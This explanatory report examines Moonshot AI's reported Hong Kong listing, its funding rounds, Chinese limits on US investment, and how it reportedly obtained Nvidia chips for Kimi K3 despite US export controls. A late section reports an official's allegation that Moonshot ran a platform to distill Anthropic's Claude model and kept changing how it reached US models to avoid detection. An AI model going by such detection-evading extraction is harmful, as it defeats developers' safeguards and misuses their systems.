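# Moonshot AI's Hong Kong IPO and the gap in US export controls

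## What The Next Web argued about Moonshot's listing

Moonshot AI is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Beijing. Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded it in March 2023. Its main product is Kimi, a chatbot and the family of language models behind it. The largest of these models, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. It is open-weight, so anyone can download those values and run the model. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot put the weights online on 27 July. K3 came close to the best American systems of that summer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks it second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-step office work.

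In the first days of September 2026, several news outlets reported that Moonshot had applied confidentially to sell shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, in a sale that might raise as much as $5 billion. On 4 September, the technology news site The Next Web published *Export controls went after China’s chips*, in which Ana Maria Constantin argued that Washington had restricted the chips Chinese AI companies need but not their fundraising. As a result, she argued, a laboratory of the kind the restrictions were meant to hold back could now raise billions with American banks running the sale. Her argument is hard to judge without some knowledge of the rules for both selling shares and exporting technology.

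### Selling shares in Hong Kong

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company issues a prospectus, which describes its business, its finances, the risks to investors and its plans for the money. The investment banks that manage the sale are called underwriters. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide from the American securities regulator, they ask large investors how many shares they would buy and at what price, record the answers in an order book, recommend a price to the company and sell the shares, mostly to institutions and wealthy clients. In some deals they also promise to buy any shares they can't sell. Their pay is typically a percentage of the offering price, so they earn more from a larger sale.

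A company may not receive all the money raised in its IPO. Most large offerings consist of new shares, and the company receives the proceeds from those, but founders and early investors sometimes sell some of their own shares in the same offering and keep the money. Once trading begins, buyers on the exchange pay the previous holders. Moonshot might therefore receive less than $5 billion from a $5 billion listing to spend on computers and researchers, and nobody outside the deal can know the split until it publishes a prospectus.

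Hong Kong also requires a sponsor, a bank or other licensed firm that vets the company and presents its application. HKEX's *Sponsors, Compliance Advisers, Overall Coordinators and Other Capital Market Intermediaries*, a chapter of the exchange's listing rules, requires the sponsor to work closely on the listing documents and make its own inquiries into the business. At least one sponsor must be independent of the applicant. The company must also wait two months after formally appointing its last sponsor before it files. If Moonshot filed in the first days of September, it must have appointed its sponsors by early July, about two weeks before K3 was released.

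Under the same rules, the banks that lead the selling are called overall coordinators. The fees that bankers loosely call underwriting fees pay for advice, marketing, building the order book, recommending prices and allocations, and placing the shares with investors. One firm can be both sponsor and overall coordinator, and every offering of this kind needs at least one firm in both roles.

An applicant's plans normally become public when it files, because it must post a draft of its listing document on the exchange's website, together with an announcement about its overall coordinators (KPMG, 2025). Hong Kong has relaxed this rule for biotechnology companies and what it calls specialist technology companies. According to the SFC, the city's securities regulator, disclosing their strategies, technology and listing plans early could harm them more than it would harm other businesses. Moonshot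 reportedly filed confidentially, which is why almost all the information circulating about its offering comes from unnamed people.

### What an export control reaches

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software and technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of them, including the limits on advanced AI chips. Some controls depend on the item and the destination country, while others depend on the customer. The best known of the customer-based controls is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies, institutions and individuals to whom nobody may send specified American items without a licence.

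According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the list began in 1997 as a warning about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. BIS has since widened the grounds to cover activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. Being listed is serious for a technology company because BIS's policy in many cases is to refuse licence applications, according to staff guidance from Berkeley Lab, an American government research laboratory.

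BIS says American companies may still do some business with a company on the Entity List, but it advises caution and tells them to treat every such transaction as a red flag. Being on the list does not in itself bar a company from receiving bank transfers. A bank does break the rules if it finances an item knowing that someone has exported it illegally or is about to. An underwriter that raises general funds for a company, however, is not ordinarily paying for a particular shipment. BIS's own guidance therefore supports The Next Web on the narrow legal point, because export controls apply to items and a share offering contains no controlled item.

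### The argument

Constantin argues in The Next Web that when Washington restricted advanced chips to slow Chinese AI, "the constraint was applied to hardware and the money was left alone." Moonshot still trained its best model on hardware from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, and the result was no "lagging imitation". Export controls govern what American companies may sell, but not which share offerings American banks may underwrite in Hong Kong. Moonshot can therefore raise money from public investors there, with Wall Street's help, to continue the work the controls were supposed to impede.

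The facts offered in support concern chips, access to chips, and capital. The article moves freely between them, but they bear on different rules.

Constantin claims that Moonshot used Nvidia hardware despite the controls. He cites multiple accounts that point to the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor for data centres, and treats the size of K3 as a measure of what the hardware made possible. The article also says that Moonshot once paused new subscriptions because it was short of processors, and calls this an unusual problem for a lab "supposedly starved of compute". That inference seems weak, because a shortage of processors is what the controls were supposed to cause. But a sudden rush of customers can exceed the capacity of any AI company, including American ones, so the episode is poor evidence for either side.

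According to The Next Web, Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 chips that it accessed through the cloud service of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company (Alibaba has denied providing Moonshot with H200s). Remote access lets a company use chips that it neither owns nor imports. If the account is right, a ban on selling chips to Moonshot could have worked as written and still left its engineers with the computing power they wanted. That would be a gap in the chip rules themselves, and restricting investment would not directly close it.

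On capital, Constantin points to public investors and above all to the banks, which one of the article's headings calls "the tell". Following a Bloomberg report of the same day, the article names China International Capital Corporation (CICC), Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs as sponsors and Bank of America as an added overall coordinator. Constantin thinks the presence of three Western banks on a Beijing laboratory's listing shows where the two economies are actually separated. The fees on an offering of this size give the banks a strong reason to take part.

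The reported syndicate shows what bankers believe the law allows, but it is weaker evidence that Moonshot depends on American banks. CICC is Chinese and Deutsche Bank is German, so half of the named syndicate would not be American even if the reports are correct. The article also does not identify the likely buyers of the shares, and an American bank can sell a Chinese company's stock largely to Asian funds.

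Constantin compares Moonshot with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is reportedly considering selling a majority stake to American companies so that it can keep buying advanced chips, while Beijing-based Moonshot is selling shares to the public with Wall Street banks running the order book. Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the same day, adds that G42 has permission to buy high-end chips without an American licence until about April 2027 and must change its corporate structure to keep buying them after that. The talks are at an early stage, and G42 has made no final decision. The options include a majority American shareholder and a new entity in the United States.

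Constantin uses the contrast to show that the American rules fall unevenly, since a company in a friendly state may have to surrender control while one in Beijing gives up presumably only a minority of its shares and gets cash. But G42 would be unlikely to consider giving up control if the chip controls had no force. Its case suggests that they tightly constrain a buyer that wants a large, open and continuing supply from American sellers. If the reports about Alibaba are right, Moonshot's case suggests that the controls have less effect on a company that can rent instead.

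Two other Chinese AI companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, before OpenAI or Anthropic had filed to go public. The Next Web remarks that nobody in Washington had outlined that sequence in 2022. Investors usually value a new company by comparing it with similar ones whose shares already trade. If the Chinese companies list first, American ones must sell shares to investors who have already seen a cheaper product with published weights. Constantin adds that Moonshot has been charging far less than its American rivals, much as the Chinese lab DeepSeek did, and that K3's release contributed to a worldwide fall in technology and semiconductor shares.

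The remark about price does not fit K3 well. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies bill). It concludes that K3, unlike DeepSeek's R1, "was not priced as a discount substitute." The claim may suit the earlier Kimi models better. The argument about export controls does not depend on it, since a Chinese laboratory that matches American quality at American prices is just as much of a problem for a policy meant to hold it back.

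### The article's cautions

The Next Web acknowledges that it had not verified the size of the offering or the list of banks, and that Moonshot had announced neither. Reports a day earlier had put the target nearer $3 billion, and Constantin treats $5 billion as the latest figure from people who were still briefing journalists. The filing was confidential, so no audited figures were public, and the timing, size, valuation and banks could all change before the sale. The article also notes a political risk. Washington blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025, and a Chinese AI company that lists has to disclose its exposure to such action.

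Other coverage supports these cautions. Osawa noted in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, first reported the filing. The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* gives the lower figure, which it took from the financial news service IFR. The Reuters account in DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* also relies on unnamed sources, and Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank declined to comment to Reuters. Moonshot told reporters that it had nothing to disclose. According to TechNode, the company had said in August that a rumour of a filing that month was untrue. The venue also became less certain within a week of the article, when Ruberry (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that Moonshot was considering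 Shanghai as well.

Constantin proposes no policy response, such as barring American banks from such offerings, putting Moonshot on the Entity List, or tightening or abandoning the chip rules. A reader who accepts the article's argument might want Washington to restrict capital too, or might conclude that chip restrictions were never going to work and that there is little sense in adding more.

### Three separate claims

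Which way to go depends on what exactly is true, and the article's thesis combines three claims that need different evidence.

One of The Next Web's claims is that the chip controls failed, though it words this carefully, writing that the policy "has not worked in the way the policy assumed". Testing the claim requires knowing which chips Moonshot used, where they were located, and whether American rules prohibited that use at the time. It also requires some idea of what Moonshot would have built if it could have bought whatever it wanted, which is much harder to establish. A policy meant to slow a competitor can partly succeed even if the competitor produces an excellent model, provided the model arrives later or costs more than it otherwise would have. K3's scores show how far behind Moonshot was in July 2026, but not how far behind it would have been without the controls.

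The article also claims that Washington never restricted capital. If this refers only to export controls, it is true almost by definition, as BIS's guidance on the Entity List confirms. But the statement that the money "was left alone" suggests something broader, and the article does not mention a Treasury programme that has banned some American investments in Chinese AI companies since January 2025. Whether the broader claim is true depends on how far that programme and similar measures apply to buying shares in a public listing.

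The remaining claim, that unrestricted capital explains the failure of chip controls, is the most demanding of the three because it is about cause. Moonshot trained and released K3 before it filed for an IPO, so money from the listing cannot have paid for that model. The funding came from earlier private investors and from customers, and the claim holds for K3 only if American money, or money that American rules could have stopped, made up an important part of it.

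The claim is more plausible for later models, but it depends on several conditions. The proceeds must go to Moonshot rather than to selling shareholders, and Moonshot must spend them on computing. It must also be unable to raise a similar sum without American banks and investors. Finally, it must be able to get restricted hardware. If the chip controls held firmly, an extra billion dollars would buy salaries, data and Chinese processors, but very little restricted hardware. The looser the controls are in practice, the more of that hardware Moonshot can buy or rent with the same money, so the importance of the gap in controls on capital depends partly on how well the chip controls work.

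## Moonshot's fundraising and its Hong Kong plan

Whether capital undid the chip controls depends partly on who has funded Moonshot so far and who would fund it through a listing. The company raised a great deal of money before it applied to list. Investors valued it at roughly $4.3 billion around the end of 2025 and at about $35 billion in late July 2026. By September it was seeking more money at a valuation of $50 billion.

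### The private rounds

Start-ups sell new shares to private investors in rounds. The share price in a round implies a value for the whole company, either before the new money arrives (the pre-money valuation) or after it (the post-money valuation). The post-money valuation is higher by the amount raised. Reporters often don't specify which one they mean, which makes Moonshot's figures look less consistent than they probably are.

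The $4.3 billion starting valuation is inferred from the headline of *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026), since a seventh of $30 billion is about $4.3 billion. The article reported on 8 June that Moonshot wanted to raise $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation, in its third round in half a year. TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) implies a starting valuation nearer $5 billion. In May, Moonshot was raising about $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

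The next round closed in late July, after the release of K3. Moonshot had first hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion but took in $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. A week earlier, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) had put the valuation at $31.5 billion. The two figures are consistent if the lower one was pre-money, since adding the $3.5 billion raised gives $35 billion.

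Moonshot then immediately returned to investors for what was meant to be its last private round before listing, and sought a pre-money valuation of $50 billion. Institutions had registered the sums they intended to commit, but Moonshot had not disclosed how much it was raising, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). By 7 October, a recent private round had valued the company at around $50 billion, according to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026). This suggests that investors accepted the asking price, though how much they invested is still unknown.

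Moonshot's revenue is small compared with these valuations. The usual measure is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which takes the income from subscriptions and other repeating payments over a short period, often a month, and scales it up to a year. Moonshot's ARR was reportedly about $100 million in March 2026, $200 million in April and $300 million in June. The June figure implies recurring income of about $25 million a month. Moonshot may never have earned $300 million in a year, and ARR does not account for costs.

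Investors valued Moonshot at about 100 times April's ARR in May and about 117 times June's in July, so the valuation rose only a little faster than ARR. The jump to $50 billion is harder to judge because the launch of K3 changed the business. Daily sales had risen at least sixfold since the launch, according to one person cited in Bloomberg's July story. If ARR had risen sixfold from June's level and stayed there, it would be about $1.8 billion, and the $50 billion valuation would be about 28 times that. But the first days after a popular release are a poor guide to a year's sales, particularly for a company that had to pause new subscriptions.

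At June's rate, Moonshot would have needed almost twelve years of revenue to match the $3.5 billion it raised in July, so investors are clearly paying for its growth. The May and July rounds together raised at least $5.5 billion from private investors, more than the highest estimate for the Hong Kong offering. This counts against the idea that Moonshot needs Wall Street's help to raise billions. But private investors pay these prices partly because they expect to sell their shares after a listing, so the prospect of an IPO may have helped Moonshot raise this money.

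### Who the investors are

China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG as investors. It says the delivery company Meituan, the telephone operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE backed the round in May. CnTechPost adds three venture capital firms: 5Y, Capital Today and ZhenFund.

None of these ten is an American company today. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan are large Chinese internet businesses, and CPE is also Chinese. China Mobile, which the state controls, is the clearest link to the government. Two of the venture firms have American roots. HSG was Sequoia Capital China, the Chinese branch of a Silicon Valley investor, until the two separated. IDG Capital grew out of the Chinese venture business of International Data Group, an American technology publisher.

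However, a venture firm may invest money from outside its home country. Several of Moonshot's early backers run dollar funds, which raise dollars from institutions outside mainland China. These institutions often include pension funds and university endowments, some of them American. American money may well have reached Moonshot through HSG or IDG Capital, but nobody outside those firms can say how much. The Bloomberg story also didn't name the buyers in the $3.5 billion round.

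The public evidence therefore only weakly supports the claim that American capital paid for K3. The named investors in the May round, the last to close before K3's release, are all Chinese, and one is state-owned. American money most plausibly came in earlier and indirectly, when Moonshot's valuation was a fraction of what it is now and its funding rounds were presumably smaller.

### Why Moonshot moved its parent company to China

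Dollar funds usually prefer to own shares in a company outside mainland China, so for more than two decades Chinese founders set up holding companies, typically in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, to own their businesses in China. Investors bought shares in the holding company, which eventually listed. Bankers call such a company a red chip. In a common variant, the variable interest entity (VIE), the offshore company controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of owning it.

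Moonshot had a structure of this kind. CnTechPost, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company had sought an exemption from Chinese regulators to keep the structure, but told shareholders by email in May 2026 that it would begin dismantling it. Dina reported that Moonshot planned to finish by the end of July. The company filed in Hong Kong about a month after that.

Since March 2023, China has required companies with offshore parents to get approval from the mainland authorities before listing abroad. Early in 2026, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) confirmed that it had told some red-chip companies to unwind their offshore structures. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the reason was a concern at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, that nobody was properly supervising how such companies spent the money they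 raised by listing (*Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny*, Reuters via Khaleej Times, 2026).

Lawyers and bankers suggested further motives in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes*. They said officials find it hard to regulate a company whose parent is abroad and want to keep important assets onshore, with AI data, models and computing among their main concerns. They also thought Beijing might want to discourage American funds from investing in strategic sectors, though no official has given that as the policy's purpose.

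Moonshot was not singled out. Hong Kong listings by companies incorporated in mainland China rose from 38 in 2024 to 102 in 2025, while listings by Chinese companies through an offshore parent fell from 31 to 29, according to counts in the same article from the law firm Han Kun, based on CSRC data. A New York listing was hardly an alternative. One lawyer described the gate to the United States as "basically locked up for now".

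Moonshot planned a joint venture structure that would let its existing foreign investors keep their stakes, and CnTechPost reported that the overhaul would not affect the company's access to dollar funds for now. But it would be harder for these investors to exit, because they could not sell during a 12-month lock-up after listing and China strictly controls moving money abroad, according to a securities professional quoted by Khaleej Times.

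Under the old structure, the proceeds of a listing would have gone first to a company in a tax haven, which could have kept some of the money there. Now they would go to a company in China, where the planning body can monitor how they are spent. An American official who worries about financing China's AI programme would presumably consider this change, which resulted from a Chinese decision, to be for the worse.

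### Beijing's limits on American money

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other Chinese regulators had told several private technology companies to reject American investment in their funding rounds unless the government approved it. The Standard's *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports* names Moonshot and StepFun, another AI start-up, among these companies. Regulators also told ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, not to let existing shareholders sell shares to American investors without approval.

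The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* traces the guidance to Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that is registered in Singapore. Meta, Facebook's American owner, announced in late 2025 that it was buying Manus for $2 billion, and critics in China complained that a rival power was getting valuable technology. The NDRC blocked the purchase in April. According to *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, this was the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its security review of foreign investment to undo a cross-border AI deal. By June, China had introduced rules that forbid companies in sensitive sectors to transfer staff abroad without approval, as Manus had done. The rules could also affect firms that want to move operations overseas to attract foreign capital, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas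 investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

The NDRC disputes part of this account. "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment," its spokesperson Li Chao told reporters in May, as quoted in The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*. Li added that such investment must comply with Chinese law and must not harm national security. Her denial does not rule out the approval requirement that Bloomberg described, because a government can require approval without telling companies to refuse all foreign money. The guidance is unpublished, so its exact terms and how strictly officials apply them are unclear.

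The Next Web's article at the time, *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*, called the guidance the "inbound mirror" of the US Treasury's outbound investment rule. The outlet had therefore described limits on American investment from both governments five months before it published its argument that Washington had not restricted investment.

A listing might weaken Beijing's limits. The reported guidance concerned private rounds, where a company can turn investors away. Once shares trade on an exchange, Moonshot can't choose who buys them, so American funds that Chinese officials had kept out of the private rounds could become shareholders. The Next Web's argument would therefore apply more strongly to the IPO than to Moonshot's past fundraising. Beijing could still prevent this, because a Hong Kong listing needs the CSRC's approval.

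### The offering so far

Moonshot had been considering a Hong Kong listing for months before it filed. China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026), an agency story from 26 March, reported early talks with CICC and Goldman Sachs. In July, just after K3 came out, the company sent its investors a resolution to approve the listing, according to Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot had judged the time right when its ARR reached $300 million, and was already preparing the listing before the model's release.

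News of the confidential filing broke on 2 September. Reuters and others reported that Moonshot aimed to raise about $3 billion, and two days later Bloomberg put the target at as much as $5 billion. Bloomberg also reported that CICC and Goldman Sachs, which had been in talks in the spring, were now sponsors along with Deutsche Bank, and that Bank of America had joined only to help sell the shares.

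Ruberry attributed the idea of a second listing in Shanghai, reported on 10 September, to Moonshot's need for cash and the crowded queue of offerings in Hong Kong. The timing suited Chinese policy, since the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, had promised in August to support Hong Kong-listed companies that want to sell shares on the mainland, according to Caixin's *China Backs Hong Kong Firms for Mainland Listings* (2026). Moonshot's move onshore had also cleared the way for it to raise money at home.

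A Shanghai listing would matter for the American argument because Shanghai and Hong Kong have different investors. Hong Kong's are highly international. Gordon (2026) explains in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* that Shanghai gives a company access to domestic capital, including many small investors, but much less to foreign funds. American banks and investors would have little part in any money Moonshot raised there, and Washington could do little to stop it from raising that money.

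The latest reported timetable dates from 7 October, when Kitson wrote that Moonshot was aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027 and might begin sounding out investors in October. This is the later end of the range in The Standard, which had also allowed for the last quarter of 2026. Moonshot still hoped to raise as much as $5 billion. But Chinese agencies had reportedly opened data-security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek, and Kitson warned that these could change the date and the valuation. The account is secondhand, from the business outlet Business AM, and leaves open how serious the investigations are.

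### What a $5 billion sale would transfer

Suppose Moonshot is worth $50 billion before the offering and sells $5 billion of new shares. The company is then worth $55 billion, including the new cash, and the new shareholders own 5/55 of it, or about 9.1%. Someone who held 10% before the sale now also holds about 9.1%, because they have the same number of shares out of a larger total.

Other assumptions change the result only slightly. If $50 billion is the value after the sale, the buyers get 10%. If existing holders sell half of the shares on offer, the buyers get about 9.5%, but Moonshot receives only $2.5 billion. A $3 billion sale of only new shares would give the buyers about 5.7%. The buyers don't come close to controlling the company in any of these cases.

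Institutions almost anywhere could buy the shares, as could individual investors in Hong Kong. Mainland investors have a harder time buying there, though the Stock Connect programme lets them trade some Hong Kong shares. American funds could take part only as far as American law allows. If they bought, for example, a fifth of a $5 billion offering, they would invest $1 billion and own about 1.8% of Moonshot.

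A ban on American buyers would then cost the company up to $1 billion, or less if other investors bought those shares. They might, since investors in the July round offered well over what Moonshot had first asked for. But that round valued Moonshot at $35 billion and came in the weeks after K3's release. In a public offering at $50 billion or more, losing a fifth of the likely buyers could force Moonshot to accept a lower price.

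### Hosting Kimi on American clouds

Moonshot could also receive American money without selling shares. China Money Network reports that the company has been discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The three would host Kimi on their cloud services and give Moonshot part of what customers pay to use it. The report describes only talks and gives no terms.

Such deals would help with a basic weakness of Moonshot's business. Other companies can run K3 themselves instead of paying Moonshot to serve it, and Dina notes that open-weight AI is proving a hard way to make money. A share of what the largest cloud companies charge would give Moonshot some income from that use. Limits on buying Moonshot's shares wouldn't affect this income, which could continue for as long as customers wanted the model. The cloud companies would also run Kimi on their own processors, so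 Moonshot could earn money from American customers without using its own scarce chips.

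## How Moonshot got Nvidia chips for Kimi K3

The Next Web's claim that the chip controls failed depends on what hardware Moonshot used for K3. Most public information about that hardware comes from a White House official's post on X, a partial denial by Alibaba and unnamed people who spoke to reporters. These accounts differ on the type of chip. The type matters because in the first half of 2026 Nvidia could lawfully sell some of its processors to China but not others.

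### What Nvidia could sell to China

The US first imposed broad limits on AI chip sales to China in October 2022. The rules covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia could no longer sell China its A100 or the new H100, the first chip in its Hopper generation, so it offered the A800 and H800, which were nearly as powerful but had slower interconnects. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s. The officials who wrote the rules hadn't known this was possible and had expected a redesign to take years.

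Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that these sales were defeating the policy, but it didn't stop them until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over roughly that year came to more than $9 billion, including sales of some chips with little use in AI. Nvidia later designed the H20, a much slower Hopper chip, for Chinese customers. The government halted H20 sales for a few months in 2025 and then allowed them again.

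The H200 is the most powerful Hopper chip. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications for licences to export it to China with a presumption of denial, so they would almost certainly fail. On 15 January, BIS began judging applications case by case for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips (Federal Register, 2026). One condition is that a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which combines its speed with the precision of its calculations, must be below 21,000.

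The exporter must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for the same chip, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The exporter must also list any remote users who are in China or have a Chinese parent company. If Alibaba obtained H200s this way and already planned to rent them to Moonshot, the application should have named Moonshot, and BIS would have a record of it.

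The relaxed policy applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped from a third country or to Chinese companies' sites abroad. A Chinese cloud company was therefore more likely to get a licence for H200s at a site in Beijing than at one in Bangkok.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, remains off limits to Chinese companies. A memo in May 2026 reaffirmed the ban, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*, and officials were examining whether firms had used a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Beijing also blocks Blackwell imports as it tries to build up its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* describes Moonshot as circumventing both countries'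 rules.

### Renting chips abroad

These rules mostly concern the movement of hardware. In January 2009, BIS advised that export controls do not cover companies that provide cloud computing capacity, and it confirmed this in 2014. Until November 2026, the controls therefore let a data centre serve customers in countries to which shipping the chips required a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

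If a Malaysian company bought H100s for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and rented them to a laboratory in Beijing, the rental would need no licence, because the chips would never enter China and the laboratory would never own them. The seller would need a licence if the laboratory's own Malaysian subsidiary bought the same chips, because the rules treat a subsidiary as Chinese if its parent is headquartered in China.

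In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Buyers in much of Southeast Asia could then get Nvidia's best chips without a licence as long as they had no Chinese parent company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware.

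Rentals that most lawyers considered legal in July 2026 could still lead to legal disputes. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, it also made claims about the legal status of existing data centres that served Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims "significant but contestable".

### The Alibaba cluster

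Alibaba is the best-documented source of chips for K3. The Next Web, following a Bloomberg report, writes that the 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud make up a substantial part of Moonshot's computing capacity. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba disputes that they were H200s but declined to say which chips were involved, and it did not deny the arrangement. The cluster's location is also unclear. Chinese cloud companies have sometimes gained access to restricted chips that foreign firms own abroad and then rented out that capacity inside China.

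DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. Moonshot's cluster could supply that many chip-hours in under six days, and an H200 does more in an hour than an H800. The comparison leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run, but it suggests that Moonshot had a great deal of computing power by the standards of Chinese laboratories a year and a half earlier.

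Whether anyone broke a rule depends on facts that neither company has published. The table shows what the legal status of the main possibilities would have been before the November 2026 rule.

| If the chips were | And they were | Then |
|---|---|---|
| H200s | in China, under a licence issued after 15 January 2026 | the supply was lawful, provided that the parties met the licence conditions |
| H200s | in China, without a licence | whoever exported them broke the rules |
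| H200s | abroad, at a site owned by a Chinese company | the seller needed a licence that BIS would probably have refused |
| H200s | abroad, owned by a non-Chinese company that rented them out | BIS's published position allowed the rental |
| H800s | in China, bought before the October 2023 change | the supply was lawful |

The timing makes it less likely, though still possible, that Moonshot used chips exported under licence. Moonshot unveiled K3 only six months after BIS began to consider H200 licences. In that time, an exporter would have had to get approval, have the chips tested and ship them, and Alibaba would have had to install them before Moonshot could use them. Moonshot may also have done some of its training on other hardware.

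If the chips arrived under licence, K3 shows what a Chinese laboratory can do with chips that Washington approved for sale, and is poor evidence that a ban failed. The Next Web treats the reported use of H200s as evidence against the controls without distinguishing licensed chips from unlicensed ones. The public record does not show whether the Alibaba cluster involved a violation.

### The Blackwell servers

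In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line. Kratsios said Moonshot had broken American export rules, but he published no evidence.

His sentence combines buying and renting, which the law treated differently. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy GB300 servers without a licence, whether it put them in China or Thailand, but it could generally rent time on GB300s that a non-Chinese company owned in Thailand. Someone familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that it had a channel to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not specify whether Moonshot rented or bought them. This supports the claim that Moonshot had access to the chips, but does not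 establish whether it broke any rule.

The Information, a technology news outlet, published a different account, which Tom's Hardware summarised. People with knowledge of the matter said that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips that two Chinese companies owned and kept in their data centres despite the restrictions. Neither company had enough for K3, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across different data centres. If those data centres were in China, someone must have broken the American ban by exporting the chips, even if Moonshot only rented them.

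These accounts could all be true, since Moonshot may have used Hopper chips for one stage of training and Blackwell chips for another, or used the Blackwells mainly for experiments. But the accounts don't support the claim that 20,000 H200s alone produced K3, and nobody outside the company knows how much each source of chips contributed.

### Accusations without a listing

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies Claude Fable 5 as the alleged target. The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to reproduce a stronger model's outputs. Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation from covert theft. He alleged that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distillation and kept changing how it reached American models to avoid detection,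 but he again published no evidence. Anthropic had previously accused Moonshot of distilling its models.

Distillation would make access to models a concern, as well as access to chips. A lab that trains its model on a competitor's outputs may need less computing power to reach the same level. If the accusation is right, K3's quality is weaker evidence of how many restricted chips Moonshot had, because some of the improvement came from work Anthropic had already done on American hardware.

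Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon warned that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". A BIS spokesperson told The Information that the bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting advanced American AI chips. An administration official said talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were preliminary. An Entity List designation would not by itself stop banks from selling Moonshot's shares.

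On 8 September, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing Moonshot and five other Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. The advisory doesn't prohibit business with the companies it names.

Even a formal recommendation may not lead to a listing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, June 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Diplomacy may therefore matter as much as the results of the BIS investigation for a company as prominent as Moonshot.

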